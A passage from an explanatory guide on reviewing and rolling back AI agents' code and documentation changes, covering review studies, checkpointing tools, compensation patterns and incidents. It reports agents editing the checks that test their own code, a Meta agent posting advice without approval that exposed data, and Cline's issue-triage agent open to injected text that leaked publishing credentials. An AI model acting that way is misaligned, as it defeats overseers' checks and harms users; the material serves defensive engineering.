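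The review rate was 82.7% for people and 63.6% for agents, a difference of about 19 percentage points. The 63.7% figure is the difference in odds, which are the share with a review divided by the share without one. The odds were 82.7/17.3 = 4.8 for people and 63.6/36.4 = 1.7 for agents.

This is still surprising, because one might expect maintainers to check an agent's work more closely than a person's. Outside contributors normally can't merge their own pull requests, so these merges can't be explained by developers merging work they had started themselves, though some of AIDev's other unreviewed merges may be. Somebody with the right to merge must have accepted each one or set up a program to do so. That person may have read the change without leaving a comment, so more checking probably happened than was recorded.

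The data also cover only merged pull requests that people or agents opened in June and July 2025, so they exclude any that reviewers rejected. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects reviewed agents' work much more often in the following months, so the gap that Soualhi and Suleiman measured may since have closed in many of them.

They also point out that passing checks can't replace a reviewer when an agent changes the automatic checks in the same pull request as the code, because a pass is then no longer independent evidence that the code works. They looked at pull requests in which agents changed both the application and the files that build, test or deploy it. In two matched samples, 43.1% and 56.2% of these merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author. A project should require a person's approval for any change to its checks, however small.

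### Comparing reviewers on known mistakes

Merge rates and review rates don't show whether a person or a model is better at finding a wrong option name. A team could test this by planting realistic mistakes in some old edits, as Biro and colleagues did with patient messages, and giving the same set to its AI reviewer and several maintainers. The set should also include correct edits to show how often each reviewer raises a false alarm, and the mistakes should be about as rare as in ordinary work.

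*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of code changes that look right but are wrong. The test included only 35 correct changes, too few to measure precisely how often a reviewer rejects correct code. Even a reviewer that accepted all 35 could wrongly reject about 8% of correct changes in the long run. If only two in every 100 edits contained a mistake, that reviewer would raise about eight false alarms per 100 edits while catching at most two mistakes.

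The study also used Claude models to judge whether the reviews had named the right fault, and a language model may favour answers that resemble its own. A documentation team can avoid this bias because it knows which mistake it planted, so it can check whether the reviewer said the option should be `--retention`.

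## How is an agent's work rolled back?

If every approver misses `--retain`, the backup project has to undo the agent's work, and how hard that is depends on how far the work has spread. Suppose the maintainers now let the nightly agent publish its own edits. One night it takes five steps:

1. It replaces `--keep` with `--retain` on the manual page, using its file-editing tool.
2. It runs a shell command that rebuilds the manual's index of options, which is a separate file.
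3. It commits both files and pushes them to the shared repository.
4. It publishes the website.
5. It emails 4,000 subscribers about the new option.

No single command undoes all five steps. The project needs several layers of rollback, and each covers only part of the damage:

| Layer | Page on the agent's machine | Index on the agent's machine | Shared repository | Website | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
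| Claude Code checkpoint | Restores it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Snapshot of the whole folder | Restores it | Restores it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Git revert | Restores it once the machine fetches the revert | Restores it in the same way | Restores the files but keeps the error in the history | Changes it only after the next publication | No effect |
| Earlier release of the site | No effect | No effect | No effect | Restores it | No effect |
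| Compensating action | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Sends a correction but recalls nothing |

### Claude Code's checkpoints

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, it copies a file before changing it with an editing tool. To go back, the user types `/rewind`, picks an earlier prompt, and chooses whether to restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring the files brings back the old text of edited files and deletes any files the agent created with its editing tools.

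The rewind undoes the first step but not the second, because Claude Code doesn't track changes made by shell commands. The manual page now lists `--keep`, but the index still lists `--retain`. The user can fix this by running the index command again, since it builds the index from the page. If the shell command had deleted a page that somebody wrote by hand and nobody had committed to Git, there would be nothing to rebuild it from.

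Anthropic says a rewind also usually doesn't undo edits made by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), by a person, or by another session, and it skips files that are links to other files. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic therefore recommends Git for permanent history.

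An unattended session that runs all night on one prompt has only one checkpoint, so rewinding discards the good edits along with the bad one. A program built with Anthropic's Agent SDK must turn on checkpointing before it starts. Rewinding with the SDK restores the files but not the conversation, so the agent may continue as if the page still said `--retain`.

### AgentRewind's snapshots

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves its state more often, each time the model decides what to do next, and restores the files and the conversation together. It records all changes in the agent's working folder, including those made by shell commands, so in the example it would restore both the page and the index.

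The agent itself decides when to go back:

1. It concludes that its current approach isn't working and asks for a list of earlier points, each with a summary of what happened next.
2. It chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong and what to try instead.
3. AgentRewind restores the folder and the conversation to that point. It takes the earlier messages and results from its log, so it doesn't run any old commands again.
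4. AgentRewind adds the note to the restored conversation, and the agent continues from there.

MettleBench, built to test the system, is a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order, which the agent can't see. When the agent submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it failed. A run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row.

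The researchers compared four strategies, with three runs of each:

| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on, while a second model blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Go back with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Rolling an agent back only part of the way can undo a mistake without losing earlier work. In one task, an agent had to repair a library for astronomy files and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It repaired the library, but then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. When the agent carried on, it made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. When it started again, it got the originals back each time but lost its repairs, and it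 failed in all 26 further attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, so it recovered the files and kept its repairs.

The researchers also tested AgentRewind with parts switched off. When it restored the conversation but not the files, GPT-5.4 completed only 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% without any rewinding, because the conversation described an earlier version of the folder than the one the agent was working in. It completed 65.9% with only the files restored, and 51.2% when the note was left out. Claude Code's menu lets users restore the conversation or the files alone, so anyone who does this should tell the agent which one was restored.

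The size of the benefit is less certain. The same researchers built AgentRewind and MettleBench, and many of MettleBench's tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, where rewinding should help most. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, the agent completed 83.1% of 89 tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% when it carried on without rewinding. The difference is four tasks, which could be due to chance.

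The agents in these tests were also repeatedly told that their work was wrong. In a further test, the agent retried 50 failed runs. It completed 15 when it could rewind and 4 when it could only continue. But nobody tells the documentation agent that `--retain` is wrong, so it would have no reason to rewind.

AgentRewind restores files but not running programs. If the agent had started a small web server to preview the manual, the server might still show the wrong page from memory. Tools such as CRIU and DMTCP can save a running program's state, and a newer system, DeltaBox, saves both files and running programs in an agent's sandbox. Restoring even a perfect copy of the agent's machine can't undo what has already left it, including the commit, the published page and the emails.

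### When a later change depends on the one being reverted

A commit includes the agent's changes whichever tool made them, so one Git revert undoes the changes to both the page and the index. A revert can't restore files that nobody committed, or anything outside the repository.

A revert gets harder once other people have built on the mistake. Suppose nobody notices `--retain` for four days, and in that time the maintainers make two changes. One adds the default value to the same line of the manual, which now reads "`--retain` (default: 10)". The other adds a tutorial on a separate page that tells readers to use `--retain`.

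When a maintainer reverts the agent's commit, Git reports a conflict because someone has since changed the same line, and the maintainer has to decide what the line should say. Git reports nothing about the tutorial, because the agent's commit didn't touch that page. The manual then uses `--keep` while the tutorial still uses `--retain`. The missing warning is worse than the conflict, since the maintainer may think that the revert removed the error everywhere.

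The maintainer could revert the later changes, from newest to oldest, and then the agent's commit. This returns the files to a consistent state but also removes the default value and the tutorial. For one wrong word, replacing every `--retain` in the project with `--retention` in a new commit is better. A full revert makes more sense when the agent's change was large or nobody knows the right text yet.

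Other Git operations can destroy work permanently. In one MettleBench task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and also recover work from branches that colleagues deleted. The deleted work survives only in commits that no branch points to. Removing the passwords ends with a clean-up that erases such commits, so an agent that removes the passwords before recovering the work loses it. Branch protection can stop an agent from rewriting the shared history, which a documentation agent should never need to do.

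### Republishing an earlier version of the website

Reverting the commit doesn't change the website until somebody publishes it again. Many projects keep a copy of the built site, called a release, each time they publish. To undo the fourth step, a maintainer tells the server to use the previous release. This can take seconds, because the files are ready and nobody has to resolve a conflict.

Going back to an old release also removes everything published after it. If the maintainers corrected six other pages during those four days, those corrections disappear from the site. If `--retain` is still in the repository, the next publication puts it back on the site. A maintainer who republishes an old release at noon therefore has to correct the repository before the agent's next run that night.

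Returning to an earlier release is riskier for a program that stores data than for a manual, because the new release may have changed the structure of the database and the old one may be unable to read it. Rolling back also doesn't change copies made elsewhere. A reader who pasted a wrong command from the manual into a script still has it, and a search engine may show the withdrawn text for a while.

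### Corrections and the saga pattern

A correction email is a compensating action, which offsets an effect that nobody can erase. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described a general method for using such actions, which they called a saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long job into small transactions that each take effect either completely or not at all. Each transaction has a compensating step that can undo its effects. If the fourth transaction fails, the software runs the compensating step for the third, then the second, then the first.

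When two steps change the same thing, the software has to undo them in reverse order. Suppose an agent changes `--keep` to `--retain` on a page, and then `--retain` to `--retention`. Undoing the second edit restores `--retain`, and then undoing the first restores `--keep`. If the software undoes the first edit first, the page ends up with `--retain`, because that is what undoing the second edit writes.

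But strict reverse order would work poorly for the five-step example. The email was the last step, so the project would send the correction first, while the manual still had the wrong name. Readers who followed a link in the correction would find the same mistake. The project should correct and republish the page first, then send the correction. Whoever writes the compensating steps has to check what each one depends on.

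Some systems use a language model for this. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticizes SagaLLM for also using prompts to find each action's inputs, because the model may invent them. In the example, a model might send the correction to the current subscribers and miss anyone who left the list after the first email. Ordinary software can avoid this by recording the recipients when it sends that email.

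Compensation can also go wrong if the project restores an agent's checkpoint afterwards. If a maintainer returns the agent to the moment before it sent the emails, it will have no record of sending them and may send them again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent works have found this problem. One of them, ACRFence, treats it as a possible attack, since someone who can trigger a rollback might get an agent to repeat a payment or regain a permission it had already used.

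One solution is to keep a record of completed outside actions where a rollback can't erase it. Each email gets an identifier, and the mail software won't send the same one twice. Another recent system, Planarian, rolls back using a saved snapshot of local files and a list of compensating actions for changes made elsewhere. This works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. If the mail service is down, someone has to send the correction later. The only way to undo an email completely is to stop it before it leaves, for example during a short delay in the outbox.

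### STRATUS's undo stack

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that repair faults in cloud services. Some agents detect and diagnose a fault, and others try to fix it. A fix might make things worse, so STRATUS must be able to undo each attempt.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS rolls back an agent's work. STRATUS first saves a checkpoint and measures how severe the fault is. It then lets an agent take a limited number of actions and records each one on a stack. If the fault is more severe at the end, an undo agent reverses the actions, starting with the newest. Otherwise, STRATUS keeps the changes. The researchers call this guarantee Transactional No-Regression.

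For example, an agent might restart a service and change its memory limit, and the share of failed requests might then rise from 5% to 20%. The undo agent would restore the old memory limit and then deal with the restart. The diagnosing agent can then try another explanation without interference from the first attempt.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. That comparison covers the whole system, so the undo stack may account for only part of the gain. The results also come from test environments, not a company's live services.

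STRATUS depends on a measurement that gets worse when an agent makes a mistake. A website's error rate doesn't change when its manual names the wrong option, so the backup project could instead count how many of the manual's commands fail its check. If the count rose after the agent's edit, software could undo the edit before anyone published it.

An undo stack is also simplest when only one agent can change the system at a time, as in STRATUS. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents' actions overlap, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. If a second agent had already translated the manual page into German, restoring the English page would leave the German one wrong.

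### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives a formal account of what an agent can undo, dividing the agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is the agent's context, meaning the messages and results it has collected, and software can always cut this back to an earlier point. The world state is the changes the agent has made outside its context, and only some of those can be undone.

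They then sort actions by their effect on the world state:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action does not change the world | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | No exact reversal exists, but another action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction |
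| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

"Read-only" would be a clearer name for the first class, because in computing an idempotent action is usually one that can change something the first time but has no further effect when repeated.

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on how a team has set up its systems. For example, a deleted customer record may be recoverable if there is a backup, but not otherwise. A team can therefore make an agent's mistakes easier to undo without changing the agent.

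Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible:

*ρ* = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools

Suppose the documentation agent has six tools: read a page, edit a page, rebuild the index, push, publish and send email. With a snapshot of the folder, the first three are idempotent or reversible. The other three are at best compensable, because other people may already have seen or copied the result. The ratio of idempotent or reversible tools to all tools is therefore 3/6 = 0.5. If the maintainers remove the email tool, it rises to 3/5 = 0.6.

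The ratio counts an agent's tools but not how often the agent uses them. Zhai and colleagues conclude that at least a share 1 − *ρ* of an agent's actions will be hard or impossible to undo, but this holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally. The documentation agent might read and edit files 97 times, then push, publish and send email once each. Only 3% of its actions would then be hard to undo, rather than the 50% implied by the ratio. The ratio is more useful for deciding which tools an agent should have than for predicting what it will do.

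They also propose a rule for when a user changes the instructions while the agent is working. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and returns to the point just before it. If the user says that the option's name is `--retention`, the agent goes back to just before the push. The wrong edit is reversible, so it stays in place and the agent corrects it as it continues.

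In tests with the model DeepSeek-V3, agents that followed this rule did about as well as agents that started again, and they wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The researchers had already sorted the simulated tools into the four classes, which a real team would have to do itself. The algorithm as printed also undoes actions from first to last, the order that left the wrong name on the page in the two-edit example. A team that uses the rule should reverse that order.

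### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API. Claude read each call with its context and judged whether the action could be undone.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules, although they checked the method on internal data where they could. Claude also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit dozens of files before it does anything that affects systems outside the machine. An agent that answers customers probably takes irreversible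 actions much more often. The sample comes from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents' work has been changing quickly.

The 0.8% share also depends on the definition of "irreversible." Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, while Zhai and colleagues would call it compensable, so the share would probably be lower by their definition.

If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, the share of tasks that an organisation can't fully undo can be much higher. For a task with 50 tool calls, each with a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. The true share of tasks is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to be concentrated in certain kinds of work.

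One approach is to check, before the agent acts, whether the action can be undone. Kang and colleagues built a system that looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed one, using a list that a person wrote for each set of tools. The system scores the sequence from 0 to 1 based on its weakest step, and blocks the proposed action if the score is below 0.80.

They tested it on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six models. Average task-completion scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, the score rose from 0.351 to 0.462 with Qwen3-8B, one of the weaker models, but fell from 0.660 to 0.541 with the stronger Qwen3.5-27B. The scores don't measure how much harm the system prevented, but the drop is a reason not to block every action that is hard to undo, since customers often want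 such actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* instead proposes requiring explicit authorisation for them.

Researchers have paid little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions, such as memories, permissions and lists of unfinished tasks. Only 27 (6%) offered any way to roll back decisions based on that information, while 269 dealt with retrieving it. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after the information became corrupted, or what resources it required.

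The review doesn't cover the whole field or every kind of rollback. Published research may lag behind commercial products, which often use Git and ordinary backups. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so they probably didn't miss a large body of it.

### Who may start a rollback?

A rollback is itself a change to the system and can do damage. If an agent restores a shared folder to last night's version, it may delete what a colleague wrote this morning. Permission to start a rollback should therefore depend on what it could destroy.

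An agent can safely rewind its own working folder, as in AgentRewind, because it can lose only its own work. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) are more cautious even there. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, the agent can request a rollback, but a separate reviewer model decides whether to allow it. The reviewer also checks the agent's progress from time to time, in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is stuck. If the reviewer approves a rollback, another step looks for the latest checkpoint without the problem, to keep as much good work as possible. The researchers report that average success rates rose by up to 6.57 percentage points.

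Ordinary software can also start a rollback. A program built with Anthropic's Agent SDK can restore the files when a condition is met, such as a test failing. This method suits faults that a program can detect reliably.

A person should decide whether to revert the agent's commit in the shared repository, because other people's changes may depend on it. For the website, any maintainer on duty should be able to republish the previous release without waiting for a second person, because readers see the wrong page in the meantime and the project has already published the earlier version once. The correction email needs the same approval as any other message to 4,000 people, since a hurried correction with another wrong name would make things worse.

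### Rehearsing a rollback

A team can't know that its rollback works until someone tries it. The backup project could rehearse on a copy of its repository and website, with a mailing list of only the maintainers. One person plants a wrong option name and lets the agent carry out all five steps. Somebody who didn't build the system then tries to undo the steps using only the written instructions.

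The maintainers should time how long the site takes to show the right page. They should also compare every file with a copy from before the exercise, because the index may still be wrong even if the page looks right. Then they should check that everyone who got the first email also got the correction, and run the agent again to see whether it sends a second email.

A second rehearsal should include a later change that builds on the mistake, such as the tutorial. Real projects often contain such changes, and a revert that works without them may fail or leave errors behind when they are present.

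The team should also rehearse restoring something old, because with Claude Code's default settings, a maintainer who tries to rewind a two-month-old session may get the message "No files were restored".

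## When is undoing a mistake afterwards good enough?

Suppose the backup project has rehearsed its rollback successfully. The maintainers still have to decide which of the nightly agent's edits to read before publication, and which to publish at once and correct if somebody complains. That depends on how much harm an error would do, and especially on how much of that harm would remain after a revert.

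### The cost of three errors

Reviewing a change before publication pays when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of the review, *p* is the chance that the change contains an error, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *L* is the loss if it gets through. The loss has three parts:

*L* = *ht* + *r* + *k*

The error does harm *h* each day for the *t* days until someone notices it. Reverting it takes effort *r*, and *k* is the harm that reverting cannot undo.

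The table applies this to three errors an agent might make in a documentation change. All the figures are invented for illustration. A review takes five minutes of a person's time at €60 an hour, so *c* is €5.

| | Typing error | Wrong installation command | Leaked password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a change contains it (*p*) | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the reviewer catches it (*d*) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
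| Harm per day (*h*) | €0.10 | €200 | €500 |
| Days until someone notices (*t*) | 60 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost of reverting (*r*) | €5 | €10 | €200 |
| Harm that no revert removes (*k*) | €0 | €100 | €20,000 |
| Total loss (*L*) | €11 | €910 | €21,200 |
| Value of a review before publication | €0.28 | €9.10 | €10.60 |
| Value of a review one day after publication | €0.15 | €6.00 | €0.25 |

The figure of €200 a day for the wrong command is based on the assumption that 20 readers each lose ten minutes. The €20,000 for the password is based on an assumed one-in-ten chance of a break-in that costs €200,000.

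A €5 review isn't worthwhile for typing errors alone, since readers will report the embarrassing ones and the rest do almost no harm. It is worthwhile for the wrong command and the password. Most of the loss from the wrong command builds up day by day, so a maintainer who reads the page the morning after publication still saves €6.00 of the possible €9.10. But nearly all the harm from the password comes from somebody copying it, and reading the page a day later saves only 25 cents. Undoing a mistake afterwards is good enough when *k* is small and somebody will notice the mistake soon.

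Whether a review before publication is worth its cost can depend on how soon users notice the error. If they reported the wrong command within one day instead of four, the loss would fall to €310 and the review would be worth only €3.10. At these figures, the review pays for itself only if the error would otherwise stay up for about two days or more.

The reviewer's attention matters just as much. If a reviewer caught one error in seven, roughly the rate of Anthropic's testers, reviewing the command would be worth about €2.60. Without any check, wrong commands would cost the project an average of €18.20 per edit, so the maintainers would need a better check, such as a program that runs the command.

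One review can catch all three errors, so reviewing a page that might contain any of them is worth about €20. Reviewing a page that only explains a concept is worth much less, because it contains no commands. A program that checks for passwords before anything leaves the agent's machine would also reduce the value of human review. The maintainers could then publish explanatory pages immediately and have a person review only the pages with commands.

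The cost of waiting for a review should be included in *c*. If the manual already shows a wrong installation command and the agent's edit corrects it, each day the edit waits for review costs readers another €200. It is better to publish such a correction first and review it the next morning.

### How often someone later fixes an agent's work

The chance of an error, *p*, is the hardest of these figures to estimate, but studies of merged pull requests give a rough lower limit. *Who Finishes the Job?* tracked pull requests by agents and people in popular AIDev projects for 30 days after merging. It looked for later fixes to any of the same files, and people and a language model judged whether each fix corrected the earlier change. Among pull requests merged by late May 2025, which could be followed for the full 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' and 2.34% of the people's needed such a fix. Within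 the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's pull request as for a person's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The true share of faulty changes is probably higher, because undiscovered errors go unfixed and the study could count only fixes that appear in AIDev as pull requests. About one in ten of the fixes it counted was probably a false match, but correcting for this lowers the agents' rate only to 3.34%.

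Half of the fixes within the 30 days came in the first week. That gives some idea of *t*, but only for code errors that people notice.

Reverts are less common evidence of the same thing, because a maintainer may correct a change without reverting it. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. The pull requests come from AIDev, so the data on agents end in July 2025:

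| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | About half the odds |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | No clear difference |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | No clear difference |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% | |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | No clear difference |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 times the odds |

These rates are probably too high. For each pull request, Kraishan searched the later history of the file it changed most and counted commits whose messages looked like reverts. That might include reverts of other changes to the same busy file. *Who Finishes the Job?* shows how large such an error can be. In that study, 22.9% of agents' merges had a later fix that touched the same file, but only 4.5% had one that corrected the merged change itself. However, Kraishan's method also misses cases where people rewrite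 bad code without calling it a revert.

The low figure for Codex is also hard to interpret. The human pull requests all come from 810 projects, where all five agents together opened only 9,750 pull requests. At least 8,000 of the Codex merges in the table must therefore come from other projects, which may revert less or give Codex easier work. Only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests have any record of review, and developers who merge that quickly may also take longer to check the code afterwards.

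### Why studies of the same kind of code disagree

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code instead of whole pull requests. They compared the lines that agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026, using a hazard ratio, which measures how likely agents' lines are to change at any given moment relative to people's. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

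The ratio for all changes was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), which shows no clear difference between agents' code and people's. The ratio for corrections, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Agents' code seemed to last about as long as people's, but a larger share of the work on it went into repairs.

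Xia and Miller also found that agents' lines changed more often, relative to people's, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The relative rate was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed merges. This is consistent with review preventing later work but doesn't establish it, because projects that review less may also differ in many other ways. The six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation.

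*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports a more favourable result from 215 AIDev projects. Agent-written lines went unchanged for longer than human-written lines, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. The difference was statistically significant when every pull request counted equally, but not when every line counted equally.

They explain the problem with an invented project of 100 pull requests, one of which adds 10,000 lines while the others add ten lines each. A week later, somebody reformats only the large one. Counted by line, 91% of the code has changed, but counted by pull request, only 1% has. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one will get a misleading picture of the project.

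In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same code to test how much such choices matter. In nearly all versions, code from the four agents that developers supervise more closely appeared to last longer than people's code. This result came mainly from Copilot.

Whether Devin's code changed sooner than people's depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. When they treated every line as separate evidence, Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of the 22 versions of the analysis that compared code across projects. But lines in one project often change together, for example when somebody reformats a folder. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 versions still showed Devin's code changing sooner. A single pull request also contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, so what happened to it strongly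 affected any average that counted lines equally.

Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of corrections on their own data. Agents' code needed fewer corrections than people's when keyword rules decided which commits were corrections (a ratio of 0.68), and more when language models decided (1.37), but neither result was statistically significant. A keyword rule counts a commit that starts with "fix:" as a correction even if it only tidies the layout.

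This makes Xia and Miller's 49% figure less certain than its confidence interval suggests. It doesn't refute their study, which used different projects and whose labels agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 100 commits. Together, the studies don't show that agents' code wears out faster than people's, but two suggest that it needs more repairs. The size of that difference depends on how the researchers define a repair.

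These averages are a weak guide to documentation. Both studies by Rahman and colleagues leave out documentation files, and the first excluded 1,446 pull requests because they changed no source code. The results also vary widely between projects. In one project, people and agents later changed 17.2% of the supervised agents' lines and 93.2% of people's. In another, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%. A team that wants to know *p* for its own manual has to measure it on that manual.

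Published figures on who does the repairs, which affects the cost *r*, also seem to conflict. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that wrote the faulty change also opened 69.6% of the fixes. But Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of all later commits that changed agents' code. The first figure covers only confirmed fixes within a month, while the second covers every kind of change over at least five months. A team may be able to leave quick repairs to the agent, but it should still set aside people's time for maintaining the code.

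### Errors that nobody reverts

A project can have a low revert rate because its agent makes few mistakes or because nobody notices them. The revert rate is roughly the share of published changes that are wrong, times the share of those errors that somebody notices, times the share of noticed errors that people revert instead of correcting with a new change.

Suppose two projects each publish 1,000 edits. In one, 10 edits are wrong, users notice 9, and the maintainers revert 6. In the other, 30 are wrong, users notice 6, and the maintainers revert 3. The second project has three times as many errors but half the revert rate. It also has 24 unnoticed errors still on its website, compared with one in the first project. If its maintainers removed a gate because the revert rate was low, they would make things worse.

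Documentation is especially prone to this. When a program crashes, it leaves an error message, but a reader who can't get a command to work may blame themselves, search elsewhere or give up. Some pages also have few readers. In the cost comparison, an error on such a page has a low *h* and a long *t*, so it may do little harm for months, then seriously harm someone who needs the page to recover lost files.

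Code can also be wrong without anyone noticing, like the merged performance changes that brought no clear gain. In *Merged, Not Measured*, only about one in nine of the agents' performance fixes came with a performance test, so most projects had no routine way to find out whether the fixes worked. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) concludes that a successful merge is not enough to judge the quality of an agent's bug fix.

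A team should count corrections as well as reverts, and record how long each error was public before someone found it. If most corrections come from one attentive user, the project depends on that user more than on its rollback. A month without complaints suggests there were few errors only if people read the pages during that time.

### What a revert leaves behind

The revert restores the page, but some readers have already acted on the mistake. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. According to The Information, the agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. It should have shown the answer only to the engineer, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*.

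Another employee followed the advice. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, this led to sensitive company and user data being open to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level, though it said nobody had misused user data. Deleting the forum post would not have secured the data, because the exposure came from system changes the employee had already made. Someone had to find those changes and undo them separately.

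For the backup manual, the equivalent is a user who ran a wrong command or saved it in a script. The maintainers can put a dated notice on the page for some months, naming the wrong command and explaining how to recover. If they corrected the page silently, a user whose backups stopped working would have no way to learn why.

Copies of the old page may also persist in search engines, browser caches, translations and downloaded PDFs. The maintainers can clear their own website's cache and ask search engines to refresh the page. For copies elsewhere, they can only publish the correction where people are likely to see it.

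Reverting a commit that contains a password doesn't remove the password, because the old commit stays in the repository's history, where anyone with read access can find it. Rewriting the history doesn't change the copies that colleagues and strangers have already downloaded. The maintainers can do that later, but they should first replace the password so that the leaked one stops working, and then check the logs for any use of it.

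Other agents may have used the text too. A support agent that answers questions from the manual may have passed `--retain` on to customers, just as Amazon's support agent would pass on an error in the documentation it reads. A coding agent in another company may have written it into a backup script. The project's own agent may have stored the wrong name in its notes and could reintroduce the mistake a week after the revert. The maintainers should search the whole repository and the agent's notes for the wrong name, and correct both before starting the next run.

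This harm usually grows while the error is public, so *k* isn't really fixed. A wrong command that one reader copied in the first hour does less lasting harm than one that 80 readers saw over four days. Noticing an error sooner therefore reduces both *ht* and *k*, except for secrets, where a single early copy can be enough to do the full harm.

### Routine tasks with too much access

So far, the loss has depended on what the agent wrote. It can be far larger if the agent's access goes beyond its task.

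Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, used another agent to sort the issues that users opened on its GitHub project. A mistake in this work should do almost no harm, since a person can change a wrong label in seconds. But according to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the agent read text from any GitHub user and could also run shell commands. It had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared an environment with the job that published new releases. An attacker who misled the agent could therefore have obtained the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

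Cline set up the agent on 21 December 2025. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. The company removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

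The false version installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' computers. That release was available for about eight hours before Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token. Rizwan describes the effect on users as low, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the release matched the previous one. But updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so users had to uninstall it themselves. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* states more cautiously that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the agent to get the credentials.

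Removing the agent took half an hour and undid the mistaken set-up, but it could not withdraw a credential that might already have leaked. Cline had checked its work on a management page that showed no active tokens, but the exposed token wasn't listed there. The company now tests whether the old credential itself still works.

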